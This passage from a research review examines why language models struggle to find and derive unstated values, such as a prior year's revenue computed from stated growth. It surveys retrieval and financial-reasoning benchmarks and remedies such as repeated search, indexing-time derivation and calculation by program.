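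Besides arithmetic, the test covers dates and world knowledge. In one of the date questions, a message from 13 October 2024 mentions a visit "seven days ago", and the question is about 6 October. Half of the documents are ten-line chats between two people, and the other half are five-sentence forum posts. A language model wrote them all, and Taghavi and colleagues threw out any from which a second model couldn't recover the intended fact. For arithmetic, they instructed the second model to calculate prices that the text gave only in relative terms, so a model can evidently do the calculation when it has one document and is told what to look for.

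The search test uses 1,500 documents of each type and style, and each question has exactly one relevant document. The measure is *nDCG@10*, or normalised discounted cumulative gain over the first ten results, which gives more credit the higher the relevant document ranks. With a single relevant document at rank $r$, a question scores

$$\frac{1}{\log_2(r + 1)} \quad \text{if } r \le 10, \text{ and } 0 \text{ otherwise.}$$

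A document in first place scores 1, one in third place 0.5 and one in tenth place about 0.29. The reported figure is the average over all questions, multiplied by 100. The best of six systems, Dragon+, averaged 14.91, while BM25, a standard word-matching method, averaged 12.24. On arithmetic questions, the best score was 14.96, and ReasonIR, a system trained for searches that need reasoning, scored 10.78, slightly below BM25.

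These scores are low, and they give no evidence that any system used the implied prices. The documents come in groups of 30 that share a speaker or a forum topic found in no other group. A system that used the name or topic to find the right group, then ordered its 30 documents at random, would average 15.1. Taghavi and colleagues report no such baseline, and the systems may not have worked this way, but none of them beat 15.1 on arithmetic.

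### The same facts among thirty documents

Taghavi and colleagues then removed the search problem by giving a language model the relevant document, either alone or among similar documents from the same group. They scored answers by *ROUGE-1 recall*, the share of words in the correct answer that also appear in the model's answer. This is close to accuracy for short answers but can give partial credit.

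| Type of question and model | 1 document | 10 documents | 30 documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic, Llama 3.3 70B | 90.13 | 16.98 | 4.42 |
| Arithmetic, GPT-4.1 | 92.12 | 23.86 | 9.28 |
| Arithmetic, o4-mini | 92.45 | 76.61 | 76.31 |
| World knowledge, GPT-4.1 | 93.24 | 62.21 | 53.91 |
| World knowledge, o4-mini | 92.34 | 88.11 | 75.44 |
| Dates, GPT-4.1 | 84.90 | 15.59 | 6.93 |
| Dates, o4-mini | 93.44 | 73.94 | 14.86 |

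A model picking one of 30 documents at random would be right about 3 percent of the time. On arithmetic, Llama and GPT-4.1 did only slightly better. Thirty forum posts came to roughly 4,000 tokens and 30 chats to roughly 17,000, so the input wasn't especially long.

GPT-4.1's score with one document doesn't establish that it can do the calculation. Each arithmetic document describes a single purchase, so a model that has only one document can name the item without working out its price. With 30 documents, it has to work out prices until it finds one that matches, which may take 30 calculations. The number of calculations and the amount of text increase together, so the test doesn't show whether GPT-4.1 does worse because it has more to read.

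The contrast with o4-mini fits this explanation. As a reasoning model, o4-mini can work through the prices one by one before it answers. GPT-4.1 had little chance to write out any steps because the prompt ended with "Answer:" and asked for only the final answer. Even with reasoning, o4-mini also collapsed on questions about dates when given 30 documents.

The similarity of the documents may also have made the task harder. *UNREAL* (2026) reports that distractors chosen by a search system lowered scores more than the same number of random ones, even though the needed passage was always in the input. In ImpliRet, all 30 documents describe purchases in nearly the same way.

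ImpliRet is the closest published test of the arithmetic in the revenue question, but it puts everything the reader needs in one document. Its example about bags also differs from the revenue question by running forwards, from the known price to the unknown one (2,000 × 0.8 = 1,600). One template for the forum posts requires division instead. A 2019 chair costs 1,650 dollars and is described as "2.5 times more expensive" than the 2016 model, and someone buys the older chair, so the reader has to work out that it cost 1,650 / 2.5 = 660 dollars. The published scores don't separate the two kinds of question, so they can't show whether division was harder.

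### No phrase to match

The obvious explanation for ImpliRet's search results is that the documents don't contain the "1,600" a system is looking for. A search for X's 2024 revenue has the same problem, since no document contains that phrase.

Attention faces a similar difficulty once the documents are in a model's context. Like many earlier tests, *NOLIMA* (Modarressi, Deilamsalehy and colleagues, 2025) hid a fact in a long text, but its question shared almost no words with that fact. In one item, described in *Tagging-Augmented Generation* (2025), the text mentions that Yuki lives next to the Semper Opera House, and the question asks which character has been to Dresden. According to The Decoder's *AI language models struggle to connect the dots in long texts*, 10 of 12 models had dropped to half of their short-text performance at 32,000 tokens.

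More recently, *Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) shows two models doing much worse on NoLiMa questions than on ordinary question answering. As inputs grew from 4,000 to 32,000 tokens, Qwen2.5-7B fell from 86.4 to 77.0 percent on a standard question-answering task and from 36.7 to 17.2 percent on NoLiMa. Qwen3-4B fell from 85.2 to 75.4 percent on the standard task and from 30.6 to 4.0 percent on NoLiMa. The tasks differ in more than shared wording, so not all of the gap comes from the missing words. Both models are also small. Frontier models do far better on short inputs, scoring 98 percent or more in a test by Banerjee and colleagues. That test uses NoLiMa material but is easier, because it adds a second sentence that states the connecting fact.

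Finding a fact without matching words also seems to depend on particular *heads*, the attention operations that a transformer layer runs side by side. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (Gema, Alex and Minervini, 2026) looks for the heads that contribute most to the right answer when they attend to the relevant sentence. Older methods look for heads that copy a word from the text, so they can miss a head that attends to "Eiffel Tower" and makes "Yuki" a more likely answer.

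When Gema and colleagues disabled the 50 highest-scoring heads in Qwen3-8B, its NoLiMa score fell from 0.401 to zero. Disabling 50 heads chosen by the older method left the score at 0.292, and disabling random heads made little difference. Disabling the highest-scoring heads also reduced the model's accuracy on MuSiQue from 0.55 to 0.08, but it could still do sums such as 47 + 23 as well as before. A model can therefore be good at arithmetic and still fail to find the numbers it should use. The researchers did not test figures given as changes, so it is unknown whether the same heads help a model connect "2025, up 20 percent" with a question about 2024.

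The revenue sentence may be harder to find than the one about Yuki. A model can learn from its training text that the Semper Opera House is in Dresden, and the two names will often occur together. It can't have learned such a link between an invented firm's 2025 growth and its 2024 revenue, so it has to apply the general rule that one year's figure and the growth since the previous year determine the previous year's figure.

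The diagnostic test in the previous section compares the original wording, "up 20 percent on the year", with "up from 100 million in 2024". A third wording, "up 20 percent from 2024", would show how much of the difficulty comes from the missing year and how much from the calculation, because it names the year in the question but still requires the division. If a model fails with the original wording but succeeds with the third, its main problem is the missing year. If it fails with both and succeeds when the sentence states the 100 million, it could find the sentence but did not work back from 120 million to 100 million.

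## How does the failure show in financial reports?

Company filings contain the information needed to answer the revenue question, but the same items recur every year under nearly the same names, so a filing offers many plausible wrong figures. Managers tend to describe results as changes, while the tables give amounts. Investors also want to compare firms, which requires several documents because each firm files separately.

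But a complete annual report usually prints last year's figures beside this year's. X's 2024 revenue would be in a table in document A, and nobody would need to divide by 1.2. It becomes an unstated value when a search system returns the paragraph about growth without the table. Other figures are missing even from complete statements. *Are the Financial Reasoning from LLMs Credible?* (Tong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses Chinese interim reports whose statements give only totals since the start of the year. If a firm's revenue was 27 million in the first quarter and 58 million in the first half, the reader has to subtract to get the second quarter's 31 million.

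### Tests that stay within one report

The early datasets left out most of these complications. *FinQA* (2021) uses earnings reports that S&P 500 companies published between 1999 and 2019, but it includes only pages with at most one table, of no more than 20 rows. *TAT-QA* (2021) also combines a table with text. *MultiHiertt* (2022) added documents with several tables and nested headings. One of its questions requires calculating the growth rate of certain leases between 2013 and 2014 from two stated amounts, which is easier than using a stated change to work out a missing amount.

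In all three collections, each question is about a single report. The excerpts are short, averaging about 1,000 tokens in FinQA and 600 in TAT-QA by Tong and colleagues' count. Documents in newer collections are much longer. In the samples that *A Table Is Worth 64 Tokens* (2026) uses, a MultiHiertt document typically has three tables on four pages, and one from the newer FinLongDocQA has 80 tables on 100 pages. Some of FinLongDocQA's evidence labels were wrong when the researchers chose their questions, which makes it hard to tell whether a model missed the evidence or misused it.

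Longer documents don't necessarily require more inference. Moslonka, de Vitry and Garnier (2026) collected 4,999 annual reports in *LEDGER*, but the tests require models to find the right page or extract reported figures. *FinDeepIndicator* (2026) reports that financial tests have generally given models the evidence or limited their search to a fixed collection.

### Several firms and several years

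*Fin-RATE* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) has three sets of 2,500 questions, one about single filings, one comparing several companies, and one following a single company over time. The questions are based on 2,472 filings by 43 companies to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, split into 15,311 passages of about 2,650 words each. Answering a question about a single filing requires one passage, while comparing companies requires an average of 5.6 and following a company over time an average of 3.0.

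DeepSeek-V3.2 drafted the questions and answers, two models checked them, and people reviewed those that passed. The drafting for the two sets that span several documents started from summaries of the filings. The questions cover risks, lawsuits and governance as well as figures, and many don't involve numbers.

In the main test, the models received the gold passages, so search could not cause an error. Three language models graded the answers, and only a complete answer with no factual errors counted as correct.

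| Model, given the gold passages | One filing | Several companies | One company over time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 92.4% | 82.7% | 85.9% |
| GPT-5 with web search | 43.0% | 43.6% | 43.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 38.6% | 28.9% | 32.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 39.9% | 13.5% | 19.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 18.1% | 3.1% | 8.2% |
| Fin-R1 (trained for finance) | 57.5% | 3.3% | 9.7% |
| Average of all 17 models | 28.8% | 10.1% | 14.4% |

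Average accuracy fell by 18.6 points between questions on one filing and questions on several companies, and by 14.4 points for questions over time. (The abstract gives these two drops in the wrong order.)

GPT-5's accuracy did not fall, but it gave more incorrect answers and fewer partly correct ones. Incorrect answers rose from 15 percent on questions about one filing to 29 percent on questions about several companies and 24 percent on questions about several time periods. GPT-5 was also one of the three graders, which may have raised its scores.

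For some weaker models, the drop is weak evidence about reasoning. On comparisons, 61 percent of DeepSeek-V3's answers were empty or irrelevant. The gold passages for a comparison average about 15,000 words, so these models may have failed because the input was long rather than because they had to combine facts.

Jiang and colleagues also labelled the errors, using 13 types. When comparing companies, the models often gave one an attribute that the filings didn't support, made claims without evidence, or confused the companies. In questions about change over time, the most common error they report was misunderstanding the request, at 35 percent of errors. Models often summarised each year when the question asked for a trend. Unsupported trends made up 8 percent of errors, and figures from the wrong period made up 5 percent. A label counted if any one of the three graders assigned it, so the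 totals probably overstate how common each type is.

### When search misses the evidence

Accuracy fell much further when Jiang and colleagues gave GPT-5 the top five search results instead of the gold passages, using 500 questions of each kind. With the best search method for each kind, GPT-5 correctly answered 26 percent of questions about a single filing, 11 percent of those about several companies and 19 percent of those about one company over time.

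For comparison questions, the first ten results contained at most about a tenth of the gold passages on average. The paper defines this measure as the share of questions with any gold passage in the results, but that definition doesn't fit its other figures. In 58 percent of questions about several companies, the search did not find evidence on every company. A model that receives figures for only one of two companies can't compare them, however well it reasons.

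The best search method depended on the question. A year is easy to match when the passage contains it, so word matching found evidence from the right year 94 percent of the time, versus 75 percent for a method that compares meanings. On questions about several companies, the meaning-based method did better, scoring 24 percent versus 10 percent for word matching.

Models can also miss evidence that is already in their input. *FinMMDocR* (Tang, E and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 1,200 questions about financial documents averaging 51 pages. The best model, o4-mini, got 58 percent right. The paper attributes 78 percent of errors to failures in understanding the document, mainly in extracting figures. In 58 percent of the questions, the reader has to supply an unstated assumption about how to calculate. The paper calls these scenarios "implicit", but they differ from cases where a value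 is missing from the documents.

### The right number for the wrong year or firm

A model may find a correct figure but tie it to the wrong subject, period, unit, population, condition or source. Smink (2026) calls this a *numerical scoping error* in *Investigating Scoping Errors in Open-Domain Numerical Reasoning*, a master's thesis at TU Delft.

Smink read the written reasoning of models on two tasks, answering FinQA questions and checking claims that contain numbers:

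| | FinQA questions | Claims to check |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning with a scoping error | 26.8% | 44.7% |
| Share of those errors that contributed to a wrong answer | 81.8% | 35.3% |
| Reasoning with a scoping error that contributed to a wrong answer | about 22% | about 16% |

The last row is the product of the first two. So scoping errors were less common in the financial questions but more harmful, probably because a calculation with one wrong input nearly always gives a wrong result, whereas a false claim can still be false for other reasons. The models had only 7 or 8 billion parameters. The percentages are consistent with samples as small as 41 and 38 pieces of reasoning, so the true rates could be quite different.

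Larger models make the same kind of mistake. In one of Jiang and colleagues' examples, a model recalled two revenue shares correctly, 70 and 65 percent, but swapped their years. In an example from Tong and colleagues, Gemini had to calculate the percentage change in a company's net assets since the same quarter a year earlier. The balance sheet showed only the current figure and the one from the start of the year, and the year-earlier figure was in another report. Gemini used the start-of-year figure and got -3.25 percent instead of -4.22 percent.

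The label "scoping error" can hide a missed inference. By Smink's definition, answering 22 million to the revenue question is a scoping error, but the documents don't state a 2024 figure for X, so the model had to infer it. To separate missed inferences from wrongly chosen figures, a researcher would have to record, for every scoping error, whether the right figure was in the text.

Models seem to confuse companies less often than they misread the companies' data, at least in one older test. *FCMR* (Kim, Kim and Kim, 2024) gives models text, a table and a chart about three companies, followed by three statements to judge true or false. In the hardest version, judging each statement requires combining facts from the text, the table and the chart. Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged all three statements correctly in 30 percent of cases, compared with about 12 percent for guessing. OpenAI's o1, an early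 reasoning model, reached 43 percent on a sample of 100.

The scoring makes these results look worse than they are. Claude judged 65.7 percent of individual statements correctly, and at that rate it would get three in a row right only 28 percent of the time. Kim and colleagues sorted 100 of Claude's errors by hand and found that 35, the largest group, came from misreading trends in charts, 16 from getting a ranking wrong, and only four from confusing companies.

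### Wrong operation or wrong arithmetic

FinIndices, a test by Tong and colleagues, gives some evidence on whether models can identify which calculation to make. Its 640 test questions ask for financial measures from the full statements of Chinese listed companies, either as one value or as a whole table. The researchers ran each question with and without the measure's formula, and let the models write out their reasoning.

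| Model | One value, with formula | One value, without | Table, with formula | Table, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 79.6% | 64.9% | 70.7% | 38.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 78.5% | 65.8% | 65.6% | 38.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 77.3% | 60.9% | 66.9% | 34.2% |

The statements were the same in both conditions, so the drop comes from not having the formula. Tong and colleagues conclude that models lack accounting knowledge, which is probably true in part. When asked for a company's "net income from value changes", one model reported a single line with a similar name, a loss of 245,236 yuan, and left out investment income of 3,136,526 yuan.

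Some measures have more than one accepted definition. In one case, a model divided profit by the assets at the end of the period and got a return of 1.208 percent, but the reference answer used average assets and got 1.217 percent. Without the formula, a model can't determine which definition is expected.

The lower scores for tables don't establish Tong and colleagues' further claim that producing a table uses up a model's capacity to reason. A table counts as correct only if every value in it is correct, and tables have 7.75 values on average. If Gemini had got each value right 79.6 percent of the time, independently of the others, it would have got about 17 percent of the tables right, but it got 71 percent right.

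A cleaner test of the operation gives the model the right figures in plain text. No research paper cited here does this with recent models, but Chauhan, Sinha and colleagues (2026) did in *AI can't read an investor deck*, written for Mercor. The company sells expert work to AI developers for training and testing models, so it has an interest in finding such weaknesses. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 each failed between five and seven of 25 tasks. Some failures came from giving an absolute difference instead of a percentage change, or from inverting a ratio, but the article gives no separate count of these mistakes.

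Arithmetic errors occur but appear to matter less. A small model in Tong and colleagues' study found the right amounts but misplaced the decimal point when converting them, giving -1,936.82 instead of -19,368.16. Claude 3.5 Sonnet once treated -5,487 as smaller than -5,543.5. In FinMMDocR, models that read the pages as images wrote programs to do their calculations. This should remove most arithmetic errors, but the best model still got 42 percent of the questions wrong.

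### How many errors come from an unstated value?

None of these studies counts the errors caused by a value that no document states. Jiang and colleagues give an example of one. A model had to compare a company's current ratio (its short-term assets divided by its short-term debts) in two different years. It invented figures instead of taking the assets and debts from the balance sheet, so it got the direction of the change wrong. The ratio was an unstated value, but the model failed at the earlier step of finding the figures to divide.

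Two of the failures that Kim and colleagues illustrate are evidence to the contrary. In both, the model had to subtract one accounting figure from another to identify the year a statement referred to. In one, it correctly calculated 3,875 - (-17,581) = 21,456 for Verizon and identified the year, but then failed to check the chart for the next fact. In the other, it used the wrong column, which had a similar name. However, the statements specified the subtraction, so the models didn't have to notice that a value was missing.

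FinIndices comes closest to measuring the problem, because many of its questions need a figure for a single quarter or for the last twelve months. To calculate the twelve-month figure, a model adds the current year-to-date total to last year's annual figure and subtracts last year's total for the same months.

Tong and colleagues divide the questions into four groups by the skills needed to answer them. The table shows the scores with the formula, then without it.

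| Skills needed | Gemini 3.1 Pro, one value | GPT-5.4, one value | Gemini 3.1 Pro, table | GPT-5.4, table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching totals for a period with balances on a date | 85% / 68% | 81% / 61% | 64% / 23% | 50% / 15% |
| The same, across different periods | 75% / 61% | 68% / 59% | 91% / 69% | 91% / 59% |
| Classifying accounting items | 76% / 63% | 72% / 48% | 64% / 23% | 73% / 18% |
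| The same, across different periods | 59% / 52% | 58% / 39% | 76% / 76% | 88% / 76% |

The examples with single quarters belong to the second row, where both models completed 29 of the 32 tables when they had the formula, a far better result than in the first row. If deriving such figures were the "fatal flaw" that the abstract describes, scores in the second row should be low in both formats. In the paper's example, the formula for quarterly growth doesn't explain how to obtain a single quarter's figure, so the model has to recognise that step itself. With only 32 questions, the true rate could be from about 76 to 97 percent, but recent reasoning models can clearly derive many unstated values from real statements.

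The scores for single values are less encouraging. Some of those questions have no answer, which may lower the scores. One is about the growth of a company's cash flow in the fourth quarter of 2023, but the model is given only the annual report. It can't subtract the first nine months from the full year without the earlier reports, so it should reply that the information is insufficient. Such questions are a useful counterpart to the unjustified refusals in LIT-RAGBench, because a model that always tries to derive a value will fail them. The paper doesn't score them separately.

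Tong and colleagues trace only one failure directly to a quarter whose figures had to be derived, and their explanation is doubtful. A model reported that a company's gross profit for the third quarter had grown by 202.25 percent, when the right answer was 58.49 percent. They say the model used nine months of the previous year's profit as the baseline, but a larger baseline would normally make growth look smaller. Elsewhere in the paper, 202.25 percent is the correct growth of the same company's *operating* profit in that quarter. The model had probably derived the quarterly figures correctly and reported the wrong measure.

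Some reference answers also seem to be wrong. In the example from the last row of the table, the formula adds three kinds of expense over the last twelve months. The paper's figures sum to 3,918.49 (in units of 10,000 yuan), but its reference answer is 3,606.24, and the only explanation given for the difference is unspecified "netting adjustments". Experts checked and corrected the test set but apparently not the development set. With the formula, Gemini completed 71 percent of the tables in the test set but 27 percent in the development set. Many of the apparent failures on the unchecked questions may therefore be errors in the answer key.

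## Which remedies work, and for which part of the failure?

A remedy helps only if it acts on the stage where the model fails. Better search does nothing for a model that already has documents A and B and doesn't divide 120 by 1.2, and a calculator does nothing for a model that never received document A. The revenue question has at least six stages:

| Stage | What can go wrong | Remedies that act on it |
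|---|---|---|
| Fetching document A | A search for X's 2024 revenue misses a sentence about 2025 | Repeated search; deriving values at indexing time |
| Recognising the sentence | The model overlooks it among distractors | Reasoning models |
| Noticing the missing value | The model takes 120 million as the 2024 figure | A written list of the values needed |
| Choosing the operation | The model takes 20 percent off 120 million | Training on composed questions; checking the result |
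| Calculating | The model gets 120 / 1.2 wrong | A program |
| Using the result | The model works out 100 million and then loses it | Written reasoning |

### Writing the steps down

Writing "120 / 1.2 = 100" makes the bridge part of the input, so it no longer matters whether the bridge would have appeared too late in the network or in a form that later layers can't use.

*Omanic* measures how much this helps on 967 four-hop questions that students checked by hand. The models answer from stored facts, without documents, but every question includes at least one calculation. One question asks which political party was founded in the home country of the author of *Candida* N years before 1968, where N is the number of ways to choose a committee of 3 from 7 candidates. The author is Bernard Shaw, from Ireland, and there are 35 possible committees, so the answer is Fine Gael, founded in 1933.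 Neither 35 nor 1933 appears in the question, so it is more like the revenue question than most multi-hop questions are.

The models answered both by choosing from four options and by writing a free answer, which had to match the reference exactly. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Four options, immediate answer | Four options, written reasoning | Free answer, immediate | Free answer, written reasoning |
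|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 49.2 | 70.8 | 22.9 | 27.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 55.4 | 73.1 | 20.7 | 14.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 44.9 | 72.6 | 23.5 | 24.0 |
| Qwen3-Max | 49.0 | 72.1 | 17.8 | 36.0 |

Written reasoning added 18 to 28 points when models chose from four options. When they answered freely, its effect ranged from a loss of 6 points to a gain of 18. Some of this difference may come from exact matching, which marks small differences in wording as wrong. But options can also help a model reach the right answer despite a small mistake, because a year that is slightly off may still lead to the right party. Models don't have this help on the revenue question.

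The gain also depended on whether the models knew the facts. When a model could answer all four components of a question separately, written reasoning raised its accuracy by 21.9 points, from roughly 60 to 82 percent. It therefore removed a little over half of the failures to combine known facts. When a model got three of the components wrong, written reasoning lowered its accuracy by 0.7 points. For a model reading documents, a passage that the search system didn't return is equivalent to a missing fact. Writing out the steps may reveal that a passage is missing, but it can't supply it.

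Errors were more common in the last hop. With written reasoning, GPT-5.4 correctly answered 93 to 96 percent of the component questions in each of the first three hops and 80 percent in the fourth. *Omanic* treats this as a bottleneck in combining facts. However, the models received the correct answers to the earlier hops in this test, so the fourth-hop questions were probably harder in themselves. Without written reasoning, the models' average error rate on the fourth hop rose from 28.3 to 33.0 percent when they had to continue from their own earlier answers. Mistakes carried over from earlier hops therefore added 4.7 points, a fairly small part of the total.

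Writing out reasoning steps takes time. *Latent Reasoning with Supervised Thinking States* (Amos, Caciularu and colleagues, 2026) describes a method meant to give the same benefit without lengthening the text. The model reads a question a few tokens at a time. After each chunk, if the text so far allows a reasoning step, a small added component produces a short thought in words. Another component compresses the thought into vectors and adds them to the next chunk near the bottom of the network, so the result passes through almost all the layers again.

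On one two-hop test, small Qwen2.5 models scored 33.5 percent after training to answer immediately, 54.8 percent with written reasoning and 54.9 percent with the added thoughts. Two other latent methods, which don't put their intermediate results into words, scored 33.7 and 28.8 percent. This fits the idea that a bridge is most useful as ordinary input. On school maths problems, though, the added thoughts reached only 42.2 percent, compared with 60.5 percent for written reasoning, so written reasoning still looks safer for deriving a number.

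### Reasoning models among distractors

Zhang and colleagues ran Qwen3-8B with its reasoning mode on and off in their test with two gold documents and 16 distractors. They conclude that with reasoning on, the model did as well among the distractors as with the gold documents alone.

That seems to be true only of NeoQA, the test that includes some unstated dates. In an appendix to the same paper, distractors did lower the model's accuracy on MuSiQue. When both gold documents were in the middle of the input, naming them still added 5.3 points on MuSiQue with reasoning on, compared with 8.6 points with it off, so reasoning had reduced the recognition problem but not removed it.

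When the model received only the gold documents, reasoning raised accuracy only slightly on MuSiQue, from 42.5 to 44.7 percent, and left it at 71.6 percent on NeoQA. In this experiment, long reasoning seems to have helped more with finding facts than with combining them.

But with reasoning off, the model still wrote an average of about 240 tokens per question on NeoQA, which is plenty for working out a date, compared with about 1,490 with reasoning on. The experiment therefore compares short written reasoning with long written reasoning, and a short derivation may need only the short kind. If so, a developer who turns reasoning on could pay six times as much for output without improving the joining stage.

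### How far the newest models get

The best models are close to reliable at finding and connecting two stated facts. In the test by Banerjee and colleagues, a Gemini 3 model still had a perfect score with a million characters of text (about 200,000 tokens) when it needed one fact, and scored 93 percent when it needed two.

Questions on real collections of documents are harder. AA-LCR has 100 questions, each on a set of documents totaling about 100,000 tokens, and answering requires combining information from several of them. Mercor's *Long Context Reasoning (AA-LCR)* lists a top score of 82.8 percent. When the test was new, reasoning training alone did not guarantee a good result. Artificial Analysis (2025), which tests models independently, reported that GPT-4.1, a non-reasoning model, could outperform the reasoning model DeepSeek R1.

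Artificial Analysis' medical test, *MLCR-AA*, leaves much more room for improvement. It asks models to combine information from long, fragmented medical records, as insurance claims handlers do. An answer passes if it is complete and doesn't contradict the records. Claude Fable 5.2 has the best pass rate, 43.9 percent. Claude Sonnet 5.5 gave complete answers most often, 64.8 percent of the time, but its pass rate was 41.7 percent, so about 23 percent of its answers were complete but contradicted the records. GPT-6.2 Sol has the highest accuracy score, 98.9 percent, but is not among the top three on pass rate, so it must have left something out of most of its answers. Omissions and contradictions seem to trade off, much as unjustified refusals and wrong answers did in LIT-RAGBench.

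A single document can be just as difficult if it is long enough. In *Post-Training Agents for Long-Document Reasoning* (2026), experts wrote questions based on their own recent work, and 71 percent of the tasks need two or more hops. GPT-5.6 Sol passed 38.5 percent of the tasks on a single try. Recurring failures in a related benchmark include misaligning tables, misreading charts, ignoring footnotes and using superseded evidence.

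None of these tests gives a separate score for unstated values, so they can't show how much of that gap remains. Their low scores also shouldn't count as evidence that the newest models can't derive a figure, since recent models often did so in the tests by Tong and colleagues. The failures on professional documents probably have more to do with charts, tables and omissions than with calculations like dividing 120 by 1.2.

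### Splitting the question and searching again

When the search system misses document A, a model can search again. Press and colleagues, who introduced the compositionality gap, also proposed a method for this called Self-Ask. It prompts a model to split a question into smaller ones and sends each to Google's search service, according to *Interleaving Retrieval with Chain-of-Thought Reasoning for Knowledge-Intensive Multi-Step Questions* (Khot, Sabharwal and colleagues, 2022).

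The IRCoT system uses the model's reasoning as the search query. It first searches with the whole question. The model then writes one sentence of reasoning, the system searches with that sentence, and the two steps alternate until the model gives an answer or has written eight sentences. For example, the article on the roller coaster Lost Gravity doesn't mention the country where the ride was made. Once the model has written that Mack Rides built it, the next search can look for that company.

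On four multi-hop tests, the share of gold paragraphs retrieved was 11 to 23 percentage points higher for IRCoT with GPT-3 than for a single search. Answer F1 rose by 7 to 13 points on three of the tests but did not improve on the fourth, where GPT-3 had probably learned much of the material in training.

*EfficientRAG* (Zhuang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses two small models to avoid calling a large model at every step. A labeler marks the useful words in each passage, and a filter builds the next query from words in the question and the marked text. To find the size of the shopping mall where the radio station KGOT has its studios, the labeler marks "KGOT in the Dimond Center", and the filter turns the question into "How large is Dimond Center?" The large model is called only once, at the end, to write the answer. The table compares the system with Self-Ask, using Llama 3 8B to write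 the answers.

| | Self-Ask | EfficientRAG |
|---|---|---|
| Gold passages found, 2WikiMultiHopQA | 88.9% | 84.1% |
| Correct answers, 2WikiMultiHopQA | 55.2% | 53.4% |
| Gold passages found, MuSiQue | 60.4% | 49.5% |
| Correct answers, MuSiQue | 27.0% | 20.0% |
| Calls to the large model per question | 7.2 | 1.0 |
| Time per question | 27.5 seconds | 3.6 seconds |

EfficientRAG saves a lot of time on 2WikiMultiHopQA and loses little accuracy, but it does clearly worse on MuSiQue, which has longer reasoning chains and fewer shortcuts.

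### Where repeated search stalls

All three systems work well when a document states the bridge, but each can fail in a different way on the revenue question, where no document states it.

Self-Ask would probably begin with the question "What was X's revenue in 2024?" The search might return a passage on X's 2024 product launches and X's report for 2022. The model could then report that the figure is unavailable, or use the 2022 figure by mistake. Rewording the question wouldn't necessarily help, because no document states the 2024 figure.

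IRCoT would find document B and write that Y's revenue in 2024 was 98 million. It then has to write about X. If the next sentence starts with "X's revenue in 2024 was", the model has to make up a number or leave the question unanswered. If it instead writes, "No document gives X's 2024 revenue, so I need its 2025 revenue and the growth that year," that sentence is a good search query because it shares "revenue" and "2025" with document A. IRCoT's prompt includes up to 15 solved questions as examples, so a developer could easily add a few that show the model writing this kind of sentence.

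EfficientRAG's filter can only reuse words from the question and the marked text, so the system can't search for information about 2025 unless a passage it has already found mentions that year. It can still succeed if the first search happens to return document A, because the large model can do the division at the end.

Mo and colleagues tested repeated search in a system similar to Self-Ask. GPT-4.1 mini rated the passages found so far as sufficient to answer 68.5 percent of first hops but only 18.5 percent of fourth hops, so there was a lot to gain from searching again. By searching again only at the hops their classifier flagged, they halved the number of extra searches to 1.3 per question without losing overall accuracy on MuSiQue. However, the extra searches helped only when the gold passage was missing.

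When a search system can't find a stated figure, it should therefore look for other figures that determine the one it needs. All the figures for X in the table are invented.

| What to search for | What a document might contain | X's 2024 revenue |
|---|---|---|
| The next year's figure and the change | 120 million in 2025, up 20 percent | 120 / 1.2 = 100 million |
| The previous year's figure and the change | 80 million in 2023, followed by growth of 25 percent | 80 × 1.25 = 100 million |
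| Parts that add up to the total | 47 million in the first half of 2024, 53 million in the second | 47 + 53 = 100 million |
| Profit and profit margin | Profit of 8 million in 2024, a margin of 8 percent | 8 / 0.08 = 100 million |

The growth figure in document A is a more precise route to X's revenue than the margin, and only the growth figure can show whether X's revenue was larger than Y's 98 million. A margin that rounds to 8 percent could be anywhere from 7.5 to 8.5 percent, which puts X's revenue between about 94 and 107 million. If a system finds two routes, it can use one to check the other.

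### Deriving values at indexing time

A retrieval system could derive implied values during *indexing*, when it prepares documents for searching before anyone asks a question. A model reading document A would add a line such as "X, revenue, 2024: 100 million, derived from 120 million in 2025, up 20 percent". A later search for X's 2024 revenue could then match that line.

The evidence for this remedy is indirect. Mo and colleagues suggest that the failures that repeated search can't fix may require better representations of the passages, and adding derived values would be one way to improve them. Adding these values also makes the task easier, because the model reads one document at a time and knows to look for implied values. The model that screened the documents for ImpliRet could recover implied prices under much the same conditions, although the screening doesn't give a success rate.

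The main drawback of deriving values in advance is that the model has to process every passage, including the many that nobody will ask about. For the financial collection by Jiang and colleagues, one call per passage would mean more than 15,000 calls before the first question. Storage is less of a problem if the system derives single values and leaves comparisons for later. A hundred firms have a hundred revenue figures for 2024 but 4,950 possible pairs to compare.

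Reading one document at a time also misses some values. If document A gave only the 120 million and a separate press release gave the 20 percent, neither would be enough alone. The system would have to store both facts by firm, measure and year, then look for combinations.

Storing a wrong value is the most serious risk. A miscalculation made while answering a question spoils only that answer, but if the model wrongly stores 96 million as X's 2024 revenue, the search system will return that figure for every later question about it, as though a document had stated it. Even a correct division can mislead, because some firms report growth at constant exchange rates or without recent acquisitions, and dividing by that growth doesn't give the revenue they reported for the year before. The system should therefore label each derived value as derived, store its formula and a link to the original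 sentence with it, and replace it if a stated figure turns up.

### Calculation by program

A model can write a short program and have a computer run it, instead of doing the arithmetic in text. For the revenue question, the program is `120 / 1.2 - 98`, which gives 2. This prevents almost all arithmetic errors, provided that the model copies the figures correctly.

Running the arithmetic as code doesn't correct a wrong choice of figure or operation. The programs `120 * 0.8 - 98` and `120 - 98` both run without errors and return the familiar wrong answers, -2 and 22. Because the results look exact, people may be less likely to suspect a mistake.

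Choosing the formula is often the hard part. Itai and colleagues define their calculation questions as those where the model must supply the formula from common sense and business knowledge. Models lost points when Tong and colleagues withheld the formula, and a program would not have restored those points.

Programs are more useful if they also record what each number means. Suppose the model has to store every figure with its firm, measure and year, and the program blocks subtraction between figures from different years. Subtracting Y's 2024 revenue from X's 2025 revenue would then produce an error showing that the model still needs a 2024 figure for X. This only works if the model labels the 120 million correctly, but the sentence containing the figure also states the label.

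### Training on composed questions

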